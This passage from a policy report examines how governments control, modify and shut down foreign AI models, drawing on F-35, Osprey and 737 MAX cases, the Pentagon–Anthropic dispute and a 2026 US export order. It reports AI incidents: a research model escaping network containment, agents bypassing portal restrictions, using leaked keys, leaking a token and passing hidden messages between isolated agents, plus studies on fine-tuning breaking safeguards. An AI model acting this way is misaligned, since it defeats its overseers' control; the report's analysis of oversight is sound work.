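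Politics explains Washington's agreement better than Israel's commercial weight does, since Israel's order was far smaller than Britain's and American military aid paid for much of it. Since 2008 US law has required the government to preserve Israel's military advantage over its neighbours, and a jet that Israel could not adapt or repair in wartime would have served that purpose badly. Few states buying AI can appeal to a similar commitment.

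Even Israel's rights do not cover the core source code, so its software runs alongside Lockheed Martin's rather than replacing it. Israel also obtained a test jet, which lets it try new equipment before fitting it to the fleet. A state with no way to test its changes would find it risky to modify the aircraft, even if it had the right to.

### The Dutch claim and the engineers' objections

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested on a radio podcast that a state might not need the supplier's permission to change a system. Discussing the possibility of wanting upgrades after American support had ended, he said "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a device means removing the manufacturer's restrictions on what software it will run. Tuinman gave no details, and Trevithick thinks he may have been speaking figuratively.

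The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) explains why the comparison with a phone is misleading. Aircraft of this kind run only signed software. The manufacturer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished program, as a supplier can with a model's weights, and signs it with a secret key. The aircraft checks the fingerprint and the signature before running the program, and only someone with the key can make a valid signature for altered code. The details of the F-35's protection are classified, so the article relies on standard practice in military avionics, but it would be strange if the F-35 fell below that standard.

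Even if a state got its own code accepted, it would still need to prove that code safe. The F-35 has more than eight million lines of code, and the supplier owns the systems for building and testing new versions. Engineers might reverse-engineer part of the program and still not know what else a change would affect. Japan avoided this problem on the FS-X by writing its own flight software from the start, which was possible only because it was developing a new aircraft.

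The Dutch government would also be acting without authority. Trevithick expects that Lockheed Martin might sue and that the United States might cut off spare parts, which would soon ground the jets. The Aviationist emphasizes a gradual loss of combat effectiveness as the software and threat data become outdated. Either outcome would be a severe consequence for one software change. Tuinman himself suggested a more modest fallback of continuing to fly the F-35 as it is, since he considers it better than other fighters even without updates.

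An ordinary computer will run an altered version of an open-weight model because it does not check whether the developer has signed the weights. A sealed installation could include such a check, since the supplier provides the hardware.

### What a state can change in an AI model

A ministry with ordinary API access can write the model's standing instructions, choose which documents it sees, and decide which databases and programs it may use. As with mission data, the state provides the content, but the supplier's system determines its effect. An instruction can't overcome a refusal from the model's training or the supplier's filters, and it may work differently on the next version. The supplier's terms can also forbid the use.

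States sometimes do not use even this power. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an American official who needed four hours on government systems for work that took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox, and no foreign supplier had imposed these limits.

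A ministry can also place its own filter between its staff and the model. The filter might remove informants' names from every request, reject a summary containing a date that does not appear in the transcript, or hold any command to shut down a server until a person approves it. The supplier doesn't control the filter, and it stays in place when the model changes. But the filter can only block or correct, so it can't make the model answer a question it refuses or improve its performance in a language it handles badly.

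To change the model's own behaviour, the state needs fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Some suppliers offer it as a service. The ministry uploads a few hundred or a few thousand inputs with good answers, and the supplier trains a separate version on its own servers. The supplier can reject examples, and it decides which of its models customers may tune. Because the supplier keeps the weights, the ministry can't move the tuned version elsewhere. When the supplier retires the underlying model, the ministry usually has to tune and test a new one.

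With open weights, the state can train the model on anything the licence allows. The main obstacle is computing power. Training all of a model's parameters usually takes about 16 bytes of memory for each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would need about 45 terabytes, the memory of more than 300 Nvidia H200 chips.

A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone. Take one block of weights, W, that forms a table of 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million numbers. Engineers add two thin tables, B with 8,000 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 8,000 columns, and train only those. The model then computes with

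W + BA

A and B together hold 256,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the 64 million in W. For Kimi K3, about 20 H200 chips could hold the original weights at one byte each, though the training calculations would need some more chips. The engineers can also easily undo a change by removing A and B, which restores the original model.

| Change | What the deploying state controls | What the supplier can veto | Nearest F-35 equivalent |
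|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools | Wording, documents, connections to other software | Uses against its terms; requests that its training or filters refuse | Mission data |
| Local filters | The whole filter | Nothing, though the filter cannot add abilities | National software beside the core system |
| Fine-tuning through the supplier's service | The training examples | The examples, the choice of model, continued access | A change Lockheed Martin makes at a customer's request |
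| Fine-tuning of open weights | Training, testing and installation | Uses outside the licence | Access to the core source code, which no foreign operator has |

The supplier's home government can also intervene. An export order that stops a supplier from serving foreign customers also ends their access to its fine-tuning service and to every version they have tuned there. But weights that a state has already downloaded stay on its computers.

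### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Contract terms can restrict what a state does with a model even if the supplier has no technical way to enforce them. In 2026 the US government found that it could not simply rewrite such terms with a US company.

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national-security work, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not alter a model, shut it down or see what staff asked it once the military or its contractor had installed it. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them and the tool could not block anything.

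Anthropic's limits on use were therefore purely contractual. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The surveillance ban would not protect people of other nationalities.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare, for which it argued Claude was not reliable enough, and on surveillance, where it argued the law had not caught up with what AI made possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions if officials called the company in real time to ask. A military customer could hardly accept that condition during an operation.

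On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. On the morning Anthropic received the notice, Michael was still exchanging draft terms with the company and wrote that they were "very close".

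The Pentagon could not get Anthropic to change its terms, so it changed suppliers. It ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Vincent reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models, and that Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.

Hegseth made the designations under two laws, and two courts have reached opposite results on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco struck down the designation made under a law aimed at sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

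On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this second law, passed in 2018, covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and that the majority held that motive did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

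The majority also made a technical argument that applies to every deploying state, including one that runs a sealed copy. Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it, and Lin observed that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would fall short. One possible reason is that no known test reliably finds a well-hidden backdoor. But that would be equally true of the models that replaced Claude, so removing one company did little to address the problem.

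Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's court database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

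A foreign ministry in the same position would have far less leverage. It has no equivalent of the Defense Production Act that it can use against an American company, and it may not have several frontier suppliers competing to replace the one it has lost. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, written as the Pentagon's deadline approached, Froman writes that other countries would be glad to have Washington's problem, as they are still trying to make sure they can get commercial AI products at all.

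### What Washington requires for itself

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) sets out the operational control the US government wants over AI systems that American personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of such a system, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

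Agencies must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. They may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House. The memorandum also calls for advanced models from several vendors and standard methods of testing them. It calls for systems that are "controllable", meaning the government can monitor them and take corrective action, and "steerable", meaning their internal behaviour can be shaped towards given objectives.

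NSPM-11 does not require suppliers to hand over weights or let agencies retrain a model. A contract clause can penalize a company for degrading a system, but it doesn't remove the company's ability to do so. The Pentagon's old arrangement with Anthropic already gave it fairly strong protection against this, since the company could not alter an installed model. The Pentagon lacked the right to use the model for every lawful purpose. Whether NSPM-11 requires that right depends on whether a contractual ban counts as "preventing use".

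A foreign government could copy most of this into its own contracts, but the American text protects only against companies and adversaries. The US government is neither, so a British version of the clause would also need a commitment from it.

### The risks of free modification

Suppliers have reasons unrelated to revenue to resist modification. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company's proposed limits came from knowing how its models behave and fail. A state that retrains a model without that knowledge may unintentionally damage the model's safeguards.

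*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to break down its refusals. This was done through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and cost less than 20 cents. Harmless training sets also weakened the refusals, though by less. A ministry that fine-tunes a model only on its own correspondence therefore still has to check the safeguards afterwards.

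The damage can also spread well beyond the subject of the training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class.

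That last result is relevant to cyber-defence units, which may have good reason to train a model on vulnerable code. The model's wider behaviour apparently depends partly on the purpose the examples imply. An engineer who copies thousands of flawed programs into a training set without the surrounding explanation could cause a problem that a test of coding skill would not reveal.

Both experiments used models that are now old, and a supplier can screen the examples its customers upload. A state working with open weights has to do its own screening. Developers can build in some protection before release. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a model's original training data, and the model then resisted further training on as much as 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. It could still use dangerous information included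 in its prompt. A state that downloads a finished model also cannot go back and filter its original training data.

A state that modifies a system has to produce its own safety evidence for the new version, even when nothing goes wrong, as Britain had to for its one-off Chinook cockpit.

On the other side, a state may need to correct a fault that the supplier will not. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked promptly with the agency and other companies to solve the problem. A health ministry in a small country might wait much longer. Its language may have too few speakers to interest the supplier, or a new national law may require every summary to include something the model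 usually leaves out. Britain made essentially this argument in 2006, when it asked to make urgent upgrades without waiting its turn.

This is a good argument for letting a state repair faults in its own services, but a much weaker one for removing protections against misuse, because people outside the state's service, and often outside its borders, would bear much of the harm. A contract could let a ministry tune a model for its language, documents and procedures while requiring it to keep the refusals that protect outsiders.

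A ministry should also use the smallest change that works. If a model leaves dates out of asylum summaries, officials can first rewrite the instructions, then add a local check that compares each summary with its transcript, and fine-tune the model only if both fail. If they do, they should keep the original ready and test both versions with the same set of forbidden requests.

The set of forbidden requests needs to be large. Suppose tuning raises the share that the model fulfils from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. With 300 requests, the ministry would expect the model to fulfil about 3 before tuning and 9 after, a difference that could be due to chance. With 3,000, it would expect about 30 and 90, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

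A state that relies on a closed model can ask for a right to fine-tune it that applies only if the supplier fails to correct a fault. The ministry using the model reports the fault with examples, and the supplier has a fixed number of days to correct it. If the supplier misses the deadline, it must open its fine-tuning service to the ministry for that purpose, run its own safety tests on the result and share the scores. The supplier keeps its weights and can still object to a dangerous change, but it can no longer leave a fault in place just because the customer is small.

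## Switching the system off safely

When neither the supplier nor the state can correct a fault quickly, the state may have to stop the system until someone does. To do this safely, the state must detect the fault, order the stop, confirm that the system has stopped, keep the service going without it, and decide when to restart. Few governments have had to stop a foreign AI model quickly, but many have grounded foreign aircraft. In two of those cases, states could order a stop immediately but found the restart much harder to control.

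### Japan grounds the Osprey

On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force Osprey, a transport aircraft, crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. Japan is the only country besides the United States that flies the Osprey, according to The Aviationist (2024). Its defence ministry grounded all 14 Japanese Ospreys the next day, PBS reports. The ministry needed nobody's permission, and it could confirm that the aircraft were grounded by checking its own airfields.

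Japan had no such power over the American Ospreys based there. The defence minister, Kihara Minoru, met the commander of US forces in Japan and asked him to ground them until the US military could confirm they were safe. The Diplomat (2023) reports that the commander thanked Japan for its help with the search but did not respond specifically to the request. The War Zone's *Calls For V-22 Osprey Grounding In Japan After Fatal Crash* (2023) reports that Japanese officials had counted 20 Osprey take-offs and landings around US bases on 30 November by 3.30 p.m.

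The United States grounded its own Osprey fleet on 6 December, a week after the crash, when its investigators suspected that a part had failed. They did not yet know why, according to the American statement that Tokyo's urban development bureau reprinted in *Announcement on the Suspension of Osprey Operations* (2023).

Japan depended on the United States to explain the Osprey crash, and it learned a good deal. The Japanese defence ministry's *Checks Before Resuming Osprey Operations* (2024) describes weekly video calls with the American office responsible for the safety of the design. Japanese pilots, mechanics and engineers also spoke directly with that office. The ministry called the exchange unprecedented, and its specialists judged the American analysis and remedies reasonable.

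But the ministry said US law barred it from disclosing details of the cause until the accident report came out, and Arab News (2024) reports that the municipalities concerned criticised the secrecy. The United States lifted its grounding on 8 March 2024. *Ground Self-Defence Force resumes Osprey flights in Japan* (The Japan News, 2024) reports that Japan's Ospreys flew again on 21 March, at first only on training flights near the airfield. The accident report came out on 1 August.

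Japanese specialists could assess the explanation they received, but they could not independently find out what else might be wrong with the aircraft. The Independent reports that in June 2024 an American admiral told Congress that restrictions on Osprey flights would continue, and that Kihara said nobody had told him in advance what the admiral would say. In December a new American analysis suggested that gearboxes with few flight hours might also fail. The US Navy recommended a second pause and then ordered extra precautions, which Japan adopted (the ministry's *Additional Measures for the Osprey*, 2024).

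In March 2024 the ministry had also said that the same part failing in this way had not caused any earlier accident. Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) summarises a later US Navy review, which linked gearbox failures to impurities in the metal that had been appearing since 2006. Both statements can be true, because a part can fail without causing a crash, but a state deciding whether to restart needs to know about the failures too.

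A GAO audit quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) found that the Osprey programme had not fully dealt with 34 known risks of component failure. It also found that the American services had no routine way to share safety information between their own Osprey units, so an ally could hardly count on hearing more than those units did.

### Europe and China ground the 737 MAX

Civil regulators have more power than Japan had over the American Ospreys, because they can close their airspace to an airliner whoever owns it. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Less than five months earlier another new 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia, killing 189. China grounded the type on 11 March because the two crashes were similar. Britain, the European Union's regulator, EASA, and many other states followed on 12 March.

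The American regulator, the FAA, said that day that its review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for grounding the aircraft. It added that no foreign authority had sent it data that would justify doing so. On 13 March Canada grounded the aircraft after seeing satellite tracking data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The FAA did the same a few hours later, citing refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

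The states that grounded the aircraft first had no more evidence than the FAA. Nobody had yet read the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders, and Britain's regulator said it was stopping flights because it lacked recorder data. EASA grounded the aircraft because it could not rule out a common cause of the two crashes, while the FAA waited for evidence of one. A deploying state can adopt EASA's rule without access to a model's weights or training records.

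Restarting flights required far more knowledge than stopping them. EASA had relied largely on the FAA's work when it first approved the 737 MAX, but it now insisted on approving the design changes itself and reviewing the flight controls more widely. Its pilots made their own test flights in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft that November and EASA in January 2021, on slightly different terms. For example, EASA let crews silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and it temporarily barred some precision approaches. China's regulator did not clear the aircraft until December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in January 2023.

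EASA could conduct this review because it already employed engineers who certify Airbus's airliners, and because Boeing needed the European market. Even so, EASA needed Boeing's data. Few ministries have comparable expertise in frontier models, and fewer have a market so valuable that a supplier would work for 22 months to regain it.

### The supplier's 35-second switch

OpenAI controls the fastest published mechanism for stopping a frontier model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *OpenAI Deploys "Control Room"* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, explains how the system works. Staff or monitoring software send the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission and refuse if it does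 not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because those computers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request that depends on it.

A ministry that uses OpenAI's models can't rely on this switch, because Control Room covers research jobs inside the company, such as training runs and tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats research, internal use and release to customers as separate stages. A summary in Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a Japanese news site (*OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safeguards*, 2026), places the 35-second stop in the research stage. Once a model is on sale, the company relies more on the model's training, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and investigations afterwards. According to Ifeng, OpenAI says its outside services have their own procedures for taking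 a deployment down, but the 35-second figure does not apply to them. There is no public sign that any customer government can trigger either kind of stop.

The technical steps are the quickest part of switching a system off. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model got round its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

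OpenAI had already set a rule for such alerts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Like EASA in 2019, OpenAI puts the burden of proof on showing that it is safe to continue. If staff use the whole half-hour, the 35-second stop is about 2 per cent of the time between alert and halt.

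A ministry can adopt the 30-minute rule immediately. It should name the officials who may order a stop, including one on duty at night, and say in advance that they will face no penalty for a false alarm. It can also ask the supplier for an emergency contact, a maximum time for acting on a request, and a written record of what the supplier stopped. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes American lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The bill would do little for a foreign ministry unless the ministry's contract also said who could request a shutdown.

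A state may also depend on the supplier to detect faults. OpenAI monitors a model's internal activity as it produces each word, which an API customer can't do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. Australia had not deployed that agent, but a ministry using the same model would have wanted to know in June. A contract should require prompt notice of serious faults in the same model, wherever they occur.

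### How to stop each form of deployment

A ministry with API access can stop its software from using the model by revoking the keys, the secret codes that the software sends with each request. It can do this without the supplier's agreement, but it has to find every key. A contractor may hold its own, and a team may have opened a second account for a trial. Blocking the connection at the ministry's firewall also stops requests made with unlisted keys, but not requests that bypass the ministry's network, such as those from an agent that a contractor runs in a commercial cloud. To confirm that access has ended, staff can send a test request with each revoked key and then check the host's usage record over the next few days.

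Revoking one company's keys will not stop the agents if their software automatically switches to another supplier's model when the first stops responding. This switching is useful during an outage but dangerous when the fault lies in the agents' instructions or in the documents they read. The ministry therefore needs a separate command that stops the agents whichever model they use.

When a model runs in a local data centre, the state orders the company that runs the site to switch it off. If the operator is local, like Delos in Germany, the state's own courts have jurisdiction over it. But several ministries may share the same installation, so the operator must be able to cut off one without stopping the others. Officials should see the operator do this before they depend on it.

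Staff can stop a sealed installation by cutting its power, and they can see that it is off. Restarting it may be harder, because the supplier owns the hardware and has usually trained the people who run it. If the supplier's home government has forbidden it to help, a shutdown meant to last a weekend could last indefinitely. During acceptance tests, the ministry's own staff should shut the installation down and restart it without help. Staff should also copy the logs before cutting the power, because investigators will need them.

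With open weights, the state controls every step of the shutdown, but it has to find all its copies of the model. Engineers may have left some on backup drives, a contractor's servers or a university's test machine. A search for the file's cryptographic fingerprint will find exact copies but miss any that someone has compressed or trained further. Very large models are easier to track down than small ones, which can run unnoticed on one desktop. Kimi K3 needs about 20 advanced chips just to hold its weights, so a forgotten copy in use would show up in an inventory of computers.

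| Step | API access | Local data centre | Sealed installation | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | State sees outputs and its own logs; supplier may see more | The same, plus what the operator reports | State and staff on site | State alone |
| Order the stop | State revokes keys and blocks connections | State instructs the operator | State cuts power or instructs staff on site | State stops each machine |
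| Confirm it | Failed test requests; host's usage record | Operator's records; inspection | Inspection | Search for every copy |
| Keep the service going | Staff or another model | Staff or another model, outside the site if the whole site stops | Staff or a model on other hardware | Staff or an earlier version the state has kept |
| Restart | Supplier must still offer a suitable version | Operator and supplier must both cooperate | May need the supplier's staff | State decides, on its own tests |

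Unlike a grounded aircraft, a rented model may have been replaced by the time an investigation ends. Amazon may cut off a customer's access to a model due to retire after 15 days without use, and an investigation could easily take longer. The ministry should ask the supplier to keep the faulty version available for testing, since otherwise nobody outside the company can reproduce the fault or show that the replacement lacks it. The ministry can then restart the system as Japan did, beginning with the least dangerous work.

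### What agents leave behind

Stopping a model does not necessarily stop the actions it has started. An agent plans with a model but acts through other software, such as a payment system or an email server, and that software will carry out any instruction it has already received, whether or not the model is still running.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency runs 400 agents on a foreign model. Each agent has placed 12 jobs in the agency's own queues, so 4,800 actions are pending, including letters, changes to payments and suspensions of claims. At 2 p.m. officials discover that the model has been misreading income statements, and they revoke its keys within a minute. The agents can no longer plan anything new. But the queues hold complete instructions, so the agency's software keeps executing them under the agents' logins at 20 a minute, and finishes all 4,800 by 6 p.m.

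Suppose instead that each agent's login expires after 15 minutes unless the agency renews it, and that the software checks the login before every action. If the agency stops renewing logins at 2 p.m., at most 300 jobs go through before the last one expires. If logins lasted a day, the agency would have to cancel each one by hand, and some systems keep accepting a login for a while after an administrator cancels it.

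The agency can act faster still if it keeps an inventory of every agent, the person responsible for it, its logins, the systems it can reach and the queues it writes to. If staff use the inventory to freeze all the queues within five minutes, 100 jobs go through and 4,700 wait.

Those 4,700 jobs can't all wait for long, because a frozen payment may leave a family without money. Suppose the inventory records the type of each job, and a fifth of them, 940, are payments due the next day. If a clerk needs six minutes to check each one against the original documents, checking them all takes 94 hours, or a day's work for 12 people. Without the inventory, clerks would have to open all 4,700 jobs to find the urgent ones, which at six minutes each would take 470 hours, or a day's work for 59 people. Either way, the agency needs clerks who still know how to assess a claim, written instructions for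 them, and access to the payment system that doesn't go through the agents.

Staff also have to review the 100 jobs that went through and look for tasks that stopped halfway. For example, an agent may have closed a claimant's old record without opening the new one. The agency can reverse a payment or restore a claim, but it can't take back a letter it has already sent.

Agents have already caused problems that this inventory would miss. TechSpot reports that OpenAI agents used developers' keys they had found online to get Census Bureau data. Cancelling the logins a ministry has issued would not disable such keys. Another OpenAI model published a researcher's access token for the software site GitHub in a public repository, where anyone could have used it after the model stopped. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to be isolated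 left one another messages as files in a shared software store. A restarted agent might read such a file and carry on. After a stop, the ministry should replace every password and key the agents could have seen and search shared storage for anything they wrote.

### Whether a customer can simply stop paying

A tool that takes no action of its own, like the Home Office's interview summariser, needs almost none of this preparation, because the customer can stop paying for it.

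Cancelling a contract is a poor way to stop a system in an emergency, because the supplier may keep the service running until the end of the billing period. Cancelling also doesn't stop queued jobs, disable leaked keys or correct wrong decisions already in government files. Requests that staff have sent may stay in the host's records for as long as the contract or the law allows.

Switching the system off also leaves the state dependent on it. Even the Pentagon, which had other American suppliers, had not quite finished replacing Anthropic's models after six months. A small ministry that has one supplier and whose experienced clerks have retired could revoke its keys in an afternoon, but it might have to restore them within the week with the fault still unfixed.

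## Keeping services running when the supplier or its government cuts access

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Governments that used them could not choose the time or have clerks ready, as they could when switching off a system themselves. At 5.21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, both released that Tuesday. Fable 5 was on general sale. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, supplied only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that find and fix security flaws. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

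Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Every organisation on it was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platform the next day, almost 19 days after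 it became unavailable. Anthropic promised customers who use the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as many ministries do, only that it would restore access as quickly as possible.

### Which governments lost what

Some foreign agencies lost access they had not yet used. South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, had joined Glasswing ten days before the order, along with Samsung and other companies. *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026) reports that they had login details but had not begun to use the model.

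The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access. This is probably an overstatement for ENISA, because one of the agency's officials confirmed after Anthropic's offer that it had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Techzine reports that ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only and without the newer version 5.1. The controls lasted less than three weeks, but ENISA waited more than three months from the first offer, partly because the two sides spent so long arguing over terms.

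Nobody has said publicly whether the order interrupted AISI's testing. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before their release, but Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records no answer on whether it could still use them. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AISI was testing Mythos 5 at the end of July, so any interruption lasted at most about seven weeks.

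Britain also asked Washington for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a Telegraph report in which an unnamed source gave the request "zero chance". Officials hinted that any relaxation would apply to all countries at once, as it did for Fable 5.

An order aimed at foreigners also cut off parts of the US National Security Agency from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). An official quoted in the article said the agency's in-house attack testers had been using Mythos under the Glasswing programme and had no separate authority to use it.

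Meanwhile, some Glasswing members kept an older version, Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. The security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed this, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. A customer already running a tested older version was in a much better position that weekend than one that had just moved everything to the newest.

### A letter to one company

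Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. It takes effect on delivery and requires no public consultation. The Commerce Department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through the interdepartmental review that a licence application gets. S&P Global (2026) also reports his warning that the bureau still had "tools at our disposal" for developers who skip the government's voluntary pre-release review.

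The legal basis fitted the order poorly. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals of every country, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It is also unclear whether using a model over a network counts as receiving an export, since the user receives only answers and the weights stay on the supplier's servers. American regulators had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 they wrote that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it.

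The government could reply in two ways. First, access may leak some of the technology, because foreign companies can ask a model a vast number of questions and train their own model on the answers (distillation). Second, the answers may count as controlled technology if they help someone build, say, a tool for cyber-attacks. Harvard Law Review considers both replies weak, since the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover remote access.

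These doubts are little comfort to a ministry. One company sued on 23 June, but by then Anthropic had been complying for 11 days. Few suppliers will risk prosecution to keep a foreign customer online.

The law is clearer on weights, which are the technology itself, and this matters to a state with a sealed copy on its premises. Lutnick's letter also covered transfers within a foreign country, which the export rules define as a change of user or purpose. Under a similar order, a government might need American permission to pass its sealed copy from the police to the army.

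### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how much it mattered. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique gave users something close to a working cyber-weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. On the day of the order, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

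Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws the technique found as minor and already known. The company later ran the same test on other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. Amazon's report contained one working attack, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on it could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

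Anthropic's version is easier to check because the company named the models, and anyone with access can repeat the test. But Anthropic ran that test itself, and the government has not published its own evaluation. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent a letter asking whether other models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The outcome somewhat favours Anthropic's version, because Washington lifted the controls after the company trained one new filter against one technique, which would be an unusually narrow remedy for a cyber-weapon.

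A foreign ministry could not have predicted the order even if it had known everything about the flaw. Its own tests might have shown that Fable 5 was no more dangerous than GPT-5.5, and it would still have lost access to the model on Friday evening.

### Iran, Turkey and Ukraine

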